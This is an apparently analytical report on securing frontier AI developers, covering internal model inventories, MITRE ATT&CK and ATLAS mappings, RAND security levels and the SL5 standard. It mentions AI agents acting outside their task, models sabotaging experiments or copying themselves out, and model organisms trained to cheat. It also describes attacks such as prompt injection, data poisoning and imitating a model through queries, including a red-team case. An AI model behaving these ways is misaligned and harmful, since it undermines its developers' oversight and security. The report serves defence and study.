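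Each handover adds a copy of the model, and the old copies are easy to forget because nobody needs them for daily work. An evaluation copy left on a test server is as useful to a thief as the copy on the serving machines, and fewer people are probably monitoring it. ETSI's end-of-life principle covers disposal when a developer decommissions or transfers a model, but developers also need a rule for surplus copies of a model that is still in service.

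### Controls that belong to no stage

Some of the most important controls apply to every stage, including the login system, staff vetting and management decisions about how much risk to accept. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend checking controls by function as well as by lifecycle stage.

A lifecycle check can miss a cross-cutting control such as staff vetting. ETSI requires security training for staff, and Booth and colleagues recommend training suited to each role, but neither document includes background checks. A developer could satisfy both and still hire a foreign agent onto its model training team. Identity management can instead be counted too many times. It appears as "access control" at every stage, so a reviewer may count it four times in the table above, although one stolen administrator account could defeat it at all four stages. Cross-cutting controls should have their own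 row, with the name of someone responsible for them.

### Development that loops back

The stages also don't happen in order. The 2010 version of Microsoft's security development lifecycle ran in sequence from requirements to release. Ee and colleagues note that practitioners may now find it outdated, because modern teams plan, build, test and release in short cycles. Frontier developers also return to earlier stages. They evaluate checkpoints while training continues, adjust a model after tests, and may train on records of how people used it.

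A developer that checks each stage only once will therefore miss later passes through it. If evaluators approve a checkpoint in March and engineers fine-tune it in April, the deployed model is no longer the one the evaluators approved. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when the developer retrains it or adds data sources. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version, with new security tests, and requires developers to check and clean their data again when they revise a model in response to user feedback.

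Tying checks to events may work better than tying them to stages in a lifecycle diagram. A new check would be due whenever someone changes the weights, copies them to a new location or gives a new group access. These events can occur in any order and any number of times. The developer's systems can detect many of them automatically if engineers built in the necessary logging early on.

### The missing stage of internal deployment

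A reviewer who works from a diagram will check only the stages it shows. In Ee and colleagues' six stages, staged release to trusted parties comes right after evaluation, with no separate stage for use by the developer's own staff. Booth and colleagues exclude deployment altogether. ETSI's definitions cover internal deployment, but it isn't a separate phase, so a reviewer who reads only the five headings could overlook it.

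This would matter less if internal models were just public models waiting for release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that may never be released in that form:

- Infrastructure models do internal work such as AI research or monitoring other models.
- "Helpful-only" models lack the built-in safeguards, so that researchers can see what a model does without them.
- Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by cheating on tasks, in order to study the behavior.
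- Some variants are more permissive or more capable in areas such as hacking or biology. Developers make them for vetted defenders, or to find out how dangerous a model could become.

The essay argues that developers should identify each internal model that poses more risk than their leading public model and give it stronger security by default. The risk comes from the models' capability, missing safeguards and access to training and deployment systems. Outsiders also have little opportunity to examine these models. The essay estimates that frontier developers' current security is broadly suited to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. It recommends protecting the riskier internal models against at least leading state-level attackers.

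OpenAI already accepts part of this. Its Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or the company expects to reach, its "Critical" capability level, whether or not it plans a release. The essay points out that a risky model could still escape this rule if the company never evaluates it, as might happen with a small research variant, or if it is riskier than other models at the "High" level below without clearly reaching "Critical".

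To find such models, a developer would need an inventory and an automated process for deciding which ones to evaluate fully. For each model, the assessors would consider what it can do, what systems it can reach, and how it differs from the model it came from. They would also consider what could happen if someone stole or tampered with it, or if it acted as an insider threat. The inventory would need enough detail to distinguish between variants. Anthropic published an inventory in its February 2026 risk report, but it appears to group variants under the main model's name. A variant without safeguards could then share an entry with the public version and get the same security.

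The strongest objection to stricter security for internal models is practical, and the essay concedes much of it. Developers make internal models so that staff can work with them, and strict controls can change where people work and what work they can do. Such controls are expensive, some of the strongest may not be feasible yet, and not every internal model needs more security. Overly burdensome rules also give researchers a reason to look for ways around them. The essay recommends consulting staff, starting with the riskiest models and using them as a trial for stronger security across the company. That seems sensible, but it's hard to judge because the essay doesn't give figures for the expense or delay.

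The case for extra security is also stronger for some internal models than for others. A thief who has the weights of a public model can often remove its safeguards with further training, so stealing the helpful-only version instead would save some effort but might not provide much new capability. Stealing a model well ahead of anything public would provide a lot. The risk of theft therefore justifies extra security mainly for more capable models. Missing safeguards matter more when an employee misuses a model without stealing it, and access to training systems matters most if the model itself misbehaves or an intruder takes control of it.

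These differences affect how much security each model needs, but a developer should still know which models it has. An inventory puts little burden on researchers, and without one the developer can't tell which models can safely stay under ordinary controls.

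## Checking controls against known attacks

A threat-based check starts from a list of known attack techniques. The reviewer picks those that could work against the developer and looks for controls that would stop or detect each one. This can reveal gaps that the functional and lifecycle checks miss. Those checks start from the developer's own work, but an attacker may find a way around a control that works as intended.

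The check has four steps:

1. Select the relevant techniques. A developer whose models never process images can leave out attacks that use altered pictures.
2. List the mitigations for each technique. A mitigation is a general way to prevent or limit an attack, such as restricting who can reach a system.
3. Turn each mitigation into specific controls, usually from SP 800-53, and find out which of them the developer has.
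4. Mark each technique as having no control, one control or several.

The table applies the last step to the eight safeguards of the generic frontier developer described earlier. The five techniques come from ATLAS, MITRE's public list of attacks on AI systems.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Safeguards that apply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks an employee into giving up login details | Physical security keys | One |
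| Exfiltration via cyber means | Sends files such as weights out over the network | Limit on outbound data; network segmentation; approval by more than one person; central monitoring | Several |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read | Automated monitors for AI agents; limited human audit of agents | Several |
| Poisoning training data | Slips harmful examples into the training set | None | None |
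| Exfiltration via the inference API | Learns a model's secrets by sending it queries | None | None |

As with the empty functions earlier, the reviewer should ask about the two empty rows before reporting them as gaps, since real developers may well screen their training data and limit customers' queries. The marks also don't show how strong the safeguards are. For example, both safeguards against prompt injection monitor what an agent does but don't make it less likely to follow the hidden instructions.

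### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's older list, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both lists, tactics are aims (such as getting into a network), techniques are methods (such as phishing), and sub-techniques are narrower methods.

ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks, mobile phones and industrial equipment. In version 20, released on October 13, 2026, the part for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also covers 178 groups of attackers, so a reviewer can begin with those most likely to target an AI developer and check the techniques they use.

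ATLAS is smaller but growing quickly. Version 5.0.0, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists under September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, as of the May 2026 release. The training organization EC-Council counts 35 mitigations.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to holding the weights, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practice on.

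CyberDefenders describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team, a group of employees who attack the company's own systems to test them. The team targeted an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. It sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, then looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly. It used those inputs to get the real model to approve requests that it should have refused. The team never touched the model's code, so a control on code changes wouldn't have stopped the attack.

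A frontier developer needs both lists because an intruder may use ordinary techniques to reach a model and AI techniques after reaching it. Neither list focuses on weight theft, but RAND has compiled a separate list of attack routes for it.

### From a technique to a control

The last technique in the table, exfiltration via the inference API, is AML.T0024 in ATLAS. An inference API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. An attacker can collect many answers and use them to infer what was in the training data or to train an imitation of the model.

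*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links AML.T0024 to a threat called "model exposure". Its mitigations are strict access controls, especially against exfiltration, and careful management of AI assets. The report then lists SP 800-53 controls for each of four parts of an AI system: its environment, platform, models and data. The list for models has 12 controls, including access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6) and protection of stored information (SC-28). To check AC-6, for example, a reviewer would look for accounts that can query models or read weight files their owners don't need.

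Even if the developer had all three controls, the reviewer would be wrong to mark AML.T0024 as having several. AC-6 and SC-28 make it harder to copy the weight file, but a customer who imitates the model from its answers never opens that file and needs only a customer's normal permissions. Kressel and colleagues list 15 different controls for model exposure across the four parts of the system, and none is specifically about how many queries a customer can send. They do recommend a limit on queries under a separate threat, denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system. But that limit applies to queries at any one time, so a customer could stay under it and keep collecting answers for months.

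Kressel and colleagues acknowledge some of this in a column on residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place. They note that sensitive information about a model may leak through authorized channels during routine use. A reviewer should therefore treat each link in a published mapping as a suggestion and work out where in the attack the control would stop it.

### Why a high coverage score can mislead

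A manager may want the marks reduced to one number. A common choice is weighted coverage:

C = Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here cᵢ is how well the developer's controls cover technique i, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and wᵢ is the weight the reviewer gives that technique. With equal weights, C is the average coverage.

Suppose the developer in the table starts screening its training data, and the reviewer generously counts every technique that has a control as fully covered. Four techniques then score 1 and the fifth scores 0, so C is 4/5, or 80 percent. But attackers can choose the fifth technique, so a rival can still imitate the model through the inference API without facing any control.

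Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the reviewer gives the uncovered technique twice the weight of the others, C falls to 4/6, or 67 percent, but the rival's chances stay the same. C can track a developer's progress through a list, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

The score also depends on the version of the list. A developer that fully covered all 112 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS 5.0.0 might cover only about two thirds of the roughly 170 in the May 2026 release, even though its controls had not changed.

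### Finding the easiest path

A path is a series of steps that leads an attacker to a goal such as stealing the weights. If the developer's controls block step j with probability bⱼ, and the steps are independent, an attempt along the whole path succeeds with probability

P = Π(1 − bⱼ)

The symbol Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Consider two paths to the weights:

- An outsider phishes an employee, moves from the employee's computer to the training cluster, and sends the weights out over the network. If controls block each of these three steps half the time, the attempt succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the time, or 12.5 percent.
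- An engineer who already has permission to read the weights copies them onto a portable drive. If controls block this single step 30 percent of the time, the attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time.

The average success rate for the two paths is about 41 percent, but an attacker who can use either one will choose the second and succeed 70 percent of the time.

This affects which improvements are worth making. If the developer raises the chance of blocking each step of the outsider's path from 50 to 90 percent, that path's success rate drops from 12.5 to 0.1 percent, but the engineer's stays at 70 percent. If the developer instead blocks the engineer's copying 80 percent of the time, the easiest path succeeds only 20 percent of the time. Blocking it 90 percent of the time lowers the engineer's success rate to 10 percent, which makes the outsider's path, at 12.5 percent, the easier one. The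 developer should therefore look for the easiest path again after each improvement.

As with the earlier formula for layers, nobody knows the probabilities well, and a common-cause failure could raise the outsider's chance of success well above 12.5 percent.

An attacker may not know which path is easiest or may be unable to use it. A criminal with one stolen password will probably try whatever that password opens, while an intelligence service can spend months comparing routes and may recruit an engineer. Planning for an attacker who takes the easiest path is therefore most realistic when the attacker is strong.

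Drawing attack paths is useful even without numbers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe Attack Flow, a tool now in version 4 that helps defenders turn evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. ATLAS case studies also list an attack's techniques in order. A reviewer can go through such a sequence to find the step, if any, at which the developer would have stopped or noticed the attacker.

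### How well the mapping works in practice

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has mapped ATT&CK techniques to SP 800-53 controls. One version has more than 6,300 links. Such a mapping takes a lot of work and judgment, and both lists keep changing, so errors are likely.

The mapping's scope matters more to a frontier developer than its occasional errors. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope*, the mapping leaves out 9 of the 20 control families, including personnel security, physical protection, audit, and incident response. It also leaves out controls that only monitor attackers, individual control enhancements, and techniques attackers use before they get in, such as gathering information about a target.

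The center left background checks, guards and logs out of its mapping because it wanted technical and operational controls that directly mitigate techniques. That's reasonable for a technical mapping, but the omitted controls are among a developer's main protections against a bribed employee. A developer could lack all of them and find no gap by using this mapping alone. ATT&CK can partly make up for the omission, since version 20 has 703 detection strategies for company networks.

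The scope also affects statistics that people derive from the mapping. One comparison covered 298 SP 800-53 controls and 188 techniques used by known criminal groups and malware. Only 101 of the controls mitigated any of the techniques, and 53 techniques had no control. Many of the other 197 controls probably belong to the families that the center left out, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. Some of the 53 techniques may also lack controls only because of the mapping's scope. An empty row can mean that the developer lacks a control, that no control exists, or that the people who made the mapping didn't look for one.

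There is less evidence on whether this method prevents attacks. In a 2020 survey of 325 enterprises, 57 percent found ATT&CK helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. The survey is old, and it measured users' opinions of ATT&CK rather than whether they suffered fewer break-ins.

Carrying out attack techniques in a controlled test gives better evidence than mapping controls to those techniques in a table, because a test can show that an existing control fails. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes MITRE's work on instructions and code for running such tests on AI systems. The first scenarios use prompt injection against a company's chatbot.

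### Newer lists of AI attacks

Other organizations have published their own lists, partly because they think ATLAS leaves too much out. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies describe AI threats.

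The most useful addition for a frontier developer is probably the detail on AI agents that work together. One objective, "communication compromise", includes impersonating an agent, altering messages between agents, and tampering with the results a tool returns to an agent. A developer with many internal agents could use this entry to check whether an agent can identify the sender of an instruction.

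Chang and colleagues also compare Cisco's framework with others on seven dimensions, giving it a "yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "yes" on only one. Cisco chose the criteria and graded its own work, and at least one grade looks too harsh. ATLAS gets a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools in December 2025, but MITRE had announced new techniques for AI agents that September. The copy of ATLAS that Kressel and colleagues printed in April already included compromising a language model's plugins, which are a kind of tool. A comparison of breadth also can't show whether reviewers find more real gaps with Cisco's list than with ATLAS.

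*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reports a test and adapts STRIDE, an older method that sorts software threats into six kinds: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It gives each kind an AI version. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training.

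The researchers tried the method in an isolated test environment on a chatbot that used the Llama-3-8b model, answered questions about a fictional company's products, and read customers' emails. They identified instructions hidden in those emails as a critical risk. They then ran 50 hostile prompts of five types, three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time. The success rate fell to 15 percent after they removed markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put markers around the email text to separate it from the chatbot's instructions.

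This is good evidence that the two fixes helped this chatbot against this kind of attack, but weak evidence for STRIDE-AI, because prompt injection was already a well-known threat and the researchers didn't compare STRIDE-AI with another way of finding it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested only one system and that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment.

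A 15 percent success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 15 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an 80 percent chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a prompt that fails once may always fail, but an attacker can also learn from failures and write better prompts.

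A frontier developer would probably do best to start with ATT&CK and ATLAS, which link techniques to documented attacks and research, and add entries from newer lists where they are relevant to its systems.

### What a list of attacks leaves out

A list of known attacks can't include one that nobody has thought of, but ATLAS does cover more than attacks that have already happened. MITRE labels each technique by the evidence for it, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. A small company might sensibly start with the mature threats, but a frontier developer should also cover the emerging ones, because the strongest attackers are the most likely to be the first to use a technique that exists only in research.

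The attack categories in these lists also change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (*Updates*, April 2026). This helps reviewers because an attacker who hides from a monitor requires different controls from one who switches it off. But anyone with an older coverage table had to reclassify part of it. CyberDefenders also still lists "defense evasion" as a tactic in the May 2026 release of ATLAS.

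ATLAS's close resemblance to ATT&CK may hide gaps. Ee and colleagues recommended in 2023 that ATLAS use more tactics specific to AI, such as compromising a training pipeline. ATLAS only partly reflects that recommendation, since 14 of its 16 tactics still come from ATT&CK. A reviewer who wants to know everything an attacker could do to a training run has to collect techniques listed under several tactics.

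A threat-based check also misses harm that no attacker caused. Kressel and colleagues point out that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks. If an engineer deletes a month of checkpoints by mistake, the developer needs the same backups as it would after sabotage, but a reviewer working through a list of attacks may not consider this case.

An AI agent that acts outside its assigned task is a harder case. The reviewer can treat it as an intruder who already has a valid account, and ATT&CK then covers much of what it might do on the network. But there is no initial break-in to check controls against, because the developer gave the agent its access.

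ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, but attackers can also use AI systems against other people. Ee and colleagues call these "effect on model" and "effect on world", and recommend a separate list for the second. ATT&CK has begun to cover some attacks of the second kind. MITRE reports that version 20 added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. Such cases help a developer judge how much damage a thief could do with its weights, though they don't show how someone might steal them.

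### Whether to publish the lists

A detailed list of attacks can also help attackers. Ee and colleagues advise the owners of such databases to "strongly consider limiting public access" for this reason. A less skilled attacker could pick attacks from the list, and an entry might describe a weakness that developers can't fix quickly.

Restricted sharing is one alternative. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) described AI Incident Sharing, a program launched that September in which organizations report attacks on AI systems. The program removes sensitive details and distributes the technical information carefully. Companies may also be more willing to report an attack if they know the details won't become public.

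The case for open publication is that far more defenders can use an open list. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "globally accessible" and says its users range from small organizations to some of the largest companies. Attackers can reach a frontier developer through its contractors and suppliers, who might never get access to a restricted list. Outside researchers can correct an open list, and outsiders can use it to question a developer's claims about its coverage. Secrecy also does little to stop skilled attackers, who already know many of the techniques.

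Much of the disagreement comes down to how detailed an entry is and how many defenders need it. A technique's name and a list of mitigations give an attacker little help, while working code can give a lot. Chang and colleagues don't catalog specific attack procedures, though their reason is that procedures are too numerous and change too fast. MITRE planned to release its code for testing chatbots against prompt injection, according to Cunningham and Dotter. That seems reasonable, since many companies run chatbots and attackers already know about prompt injection. Publishing an unfixed way into the training clusters of three or four developers would be much harder to justify, because whoever found it could tell those developers directly.

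## Setting the required strength by type of attacker

Quick software updates, like the two-person approval described earlier, can stop a criminal and still fail against an intelligence service. If a developer installs every security update within a day of its release, a criminal who relies on published flaws will find little to exploit. But an intelligence service may have a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about yet and so hasn't fixed. The developer would then still have a gap against the intelligence service, even with the control in place.

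The usual scale for choosing which attacker to plan for comes from RAND.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), according to their resources and abilities. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The report then defines five security levels, each by the class of attacker it should resist.

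| Level | Attackers to resist | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies, in the kind of operation they can carry out more than 100 times a year |
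| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states |

The same intelligence agency can fall in OC4 or OC5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but makes a weaker claim for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

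To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, tapping cables and seizing a building by military force. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND treated an attack as a threat from any class that scored above 1. It generally put the defenses against an attack in the lowest level where the attack was a threat, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

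Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker attacker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer that plans to resist only criminals can reasonably ignore those eight. If it later decides to resist states, all eight become gaps, even though its systems have not changed.

The scores are rough estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security, so an attacker who tries repeatedly would have a better chance. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, partly because most advanced attacks never become public.

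The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything required for SL1 to SL3. Because attackers can take the easiest path, a developer with SL4 network security and SL2 guards has only SL2 protection against someone who can walk into the building.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A developer could meet SL4 and still be easy to sabotage with poisoned data. It could also lose its research methods, which RAND covers separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack routes for these methods and has its own five-level scale. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow many of the practices in the lower levels of that scale.

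### How limits on copying change from SL2 to SL5

Every level from SL2 to SL5 has some limit on copying the weights. The table shows how that limit changes and why each version may fail against a stronger attacker.

| Level | Limits on copying the weights | Why a stronger attacker may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices; staff log in with physical security keys; the company logs access and tracks copies | An employee with access can still make a copy |
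| SL3 | Few people have access, and only through software designed to make copying hard; sensitive actions need several people's approval | A state may have a zero-day for that software |
| SL4 | Storage is isolated; hardware limits how fast data can leave; processors protect the weights during use | A top-priority operation can spend years on insiders, suppliers and hardware |
| SL5 | Except for serving customers, weights stay on a network with no outside connection; everyone is supervised; even approved staff can't take out large amounts of data | Some experts think no system can seriously hinder OC5 |

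A reviewer who only asked whether the developer limits copying would get a "yes" at all four levels.

Even the SL2 version isn't universal. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the director of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. A developer can still rely on well-designed software at critical points under SL3, but at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at those points, because states have so many zero-days. RAND wants specialized hardware to enforce the most important rules. One example is confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use.

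RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Eight layers that share a tenth of their failures would be hardly better than four, according to the earlier formula for common-cause failures.

The hardware limit on outgoing data is easier to calculate. If a model takes up S bytes and at most r bytes can leave each second, copying all of it takes at least

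T = S / r

RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes. A 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. Limiting the transfer speed slows theft even if nobody notices it, but doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

The limit can also restrict legitimate work, which uses the same connection. Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words, so the slower limit would support only about 40 AI agents if each wrote 40 words a second. The faster limit would support about 4,000, but would give the developer just over three weeks to notice the theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some thought it was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. They may have had different workloads in mind, since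 the limit is much less disruptive if few answers need to leave the secure area.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

### How the SL5 Task Force built its standard

RAND says its lists are benchmarks, not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write such a standard for the top level. Its 43 controls are a useful example of how to derive a list of requirements from a type of attacker.

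Thiergart and colleagues start with a threat model of an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion and state support. The main target is a company close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, much of a model's value would come from the research it does inside the company, so a state would have a strong reason to steal it or to stop a rival from having it. The standard protects more than RAND's scale does. It covers research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

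As a starting point, Thiergart and colleagues took their control texts from SP 800-53 because high-security organizations already use it. They plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for classified cloud systems. For buildings, they borrowed from the government's rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence.

They then chose controls by how long each takes to put in place. A company can change a password rule in a day. But the security features of an AI chip have to be in the design before it goes to the factory, and a buyer who asks for them after the chip is on sale is years too late. Walls that block radio signals are also much easier to build in than to add later. Vetting programs need trained investigators and legal advice. This is why the first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce. The task force wants developers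 to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. (Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months.)

Thiergart and colleagues changed the controls in several ways:

- **Filling in a blank.** NIST's control on diversity (SC-29) lets each organization decide which components should come from varied sources. The SL5 version names the devices that encrypt traffic between sites and requires two in a row from different suppliers, so that one supplier's flaw doesn't expose the traffic.
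- **Widening a term.** The control on malicious code (SI-3) now also covers poisoned training data and prompts meant to make a model misbehave.
- **Making a rule stricter.** Government rules require physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 version requires them for all traffic that leaves the secure zone from systems holding the weights, even if it is encrypted.
- **Adding requirements from elsewhere.** The construction rules have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so they have their own section.

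The resulting design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each of which sits inside a single building and runs only approved and signed code. Researchers and AI agents run experiments outside the enclaves, on a wider network that is also cut off from the internet. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites might find this design unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for other ideas.

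### What the first version leaves out

Version 0.1, dated March 2026, has 43 controls from 10 of the 20 families in SP 800-53. Nearly half cover either the protection of systems and communications (11) or the supply chain (9). None come from the families for audit, incident response, contingency planning or media protection. The lack of media protection controls matters because the design relies on people carrying encrypted drives between buildings, and that family covers how to handle them. A reviewer should therefore use this version together with an existing high-security baseline.

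It doesn't include controls specifically for a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a form of insider threat and expect defenses against states to help with it. The limit on outgoing data probably does help, since it works the same way whoever is sending the data. But it may not stop an AI agent from subtly spoiling an experiment, because the agent may not need to send anything out.

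The secure network also has no systems that the public can reach, so there is no design here for a developer that wants to sell access to its best model while protecting it at SL5. RAND had no such design either and called for research on special hardware for serving customers.

For some controls, nobody knows whether a strong enough version exists. The standard requires companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A company's own security chief certifies its buildings, which may provide little assurance. A developer could follow these requirements exactly and still fall short of SL5, so a gap analysis should list these controls as unproven.

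### What developers say they are aiming for

Developers' published targets vary in how clearly they name an attacker. Most of the targets below date from 2025, and developers often revise the policies that contain them, so a reviewer should check which version is in force.

- **Anthropic** named the attackers it excluded. Its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop most attempts to steal weights, but not state programs that specifically target the company or about ten non-state groups with similar abilities. It also excluded insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights, an exception that Anthropic added shortly before the standard took effect. It planned a later standard, ASL-4, to resist states. In February 2026, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.
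- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. SL4 was for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.
- **OpenAI** didn't name an attacker. Its Preparedness Framework described a "High" security standard in general terms and left the "Critical" one for later.
- **Meta**, in its Frontier AI Framework, promised to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That sets a limit on effort without saying which attackers the company should stop.
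- **xAI**, in its risk management framework, aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, which is roughly SL3.

A security target is much easier to check when it names the attacker. A reviewer can compare Google DeepMind's target with RAND's list for that level and mark what is missing. To do the same with OpenAI's "High" standard, she must first decide which attackers it should stop. Anthropic's exclusions are useful for the same reason, although the insider exclusion is broad. A criminal who takes over an excluded employee's account has the same access as the employee, so a system that is weak against insiders may also be weak against outsiders.

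The targets were also conditional. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Google DeepMind described its levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

### How much is enough

Critics think these targets are too low for the models that developers expect to build. If a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer has no lead and so no time to spend on safety. On this view, SL3 or SL4 is inadequate for such a model, and companies need to start on SL5 now because preparing for it takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology, where the task force is based, thinks that on the current path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

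In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, explains why companies may spend too little on security if left to themselves. They bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with a model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

The main argument against strict security is that it costs money and slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. The world might then be no safer. RAND accepts that higher levels may require sacrifices in efficiency, and the measures its experts expected to hurt productivity most were also among the most controversial.

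Some people also doubt that any company can resist a determined state. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker to those who thought no system would seriously hinder OC5. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason to distrust any near-term claim to have reached SL5, but a weaker reason not to try, because a theft that takes three years does much less damage than one that takes three weeks, especially if the model is outdated by then.

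As a compromise, Nevo and the task force propose preparing for SL5 without using it yet. Developers and governments would design the chips, construct the buildings and train the staff, then switch to SL5 when a model warrants it. This wouldn't slow research in the meantime, but Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. A company under competitive pressure might also keep putting off the switch until after a theft.

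The compromise still seems better than waiting, because nobody can speed up the slowest parts of SL5 in an emergency and a government could share the cost. It is harder to say whether a company should operate at SL5, and better evidence would help.

Realistic attacks would be the most direct test. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins, deception and insiders' login details. If they regularly stole the weights from a company with full SL3 security, that would refute the claim that SL3 is enough against states. Failed attacks would be weaker evidence. A team with a 25 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. Ten quarterly tests also take two and a half years, and even a very good test team won't have a billion dollars and years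 to prepare.

The dispute over how much security slows research should be easier to settle. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. A developer could move one research team into such a facility and compare its output with that of a similar team outside. It could also measure how much data the team needs to send out, which would show whether the team could still work under a data rate limit low enough to stop theft.

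The required security level depends on the value of a stolen model as much as on the cost of protecting it. If competitors can train an equal model within a few months, the thief's advantage lasts only that long, and SL5 may not be worth its cost. But a few months could be decisive if the model can do most of the work of improving itself. To help estimate a model's value to a thief, developers could measure how much their internal models speed up their research and track how quickly competitors catch up with each new model.

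## Mapping controls onto risk management standards

A developer often has to explain the same controls to several audiences. A government customer may want them listed against SP 800-53, a business customer may want a certificate under an international standard, and the developer's own risk committee may work from an AI risk framework. If the developer reviews every quarter who can read its model weights, the record of that review can serve as evidence for all three. A mapping records how the entries in one document relate to those in another, so the developer can see where to reuse the same evidence.

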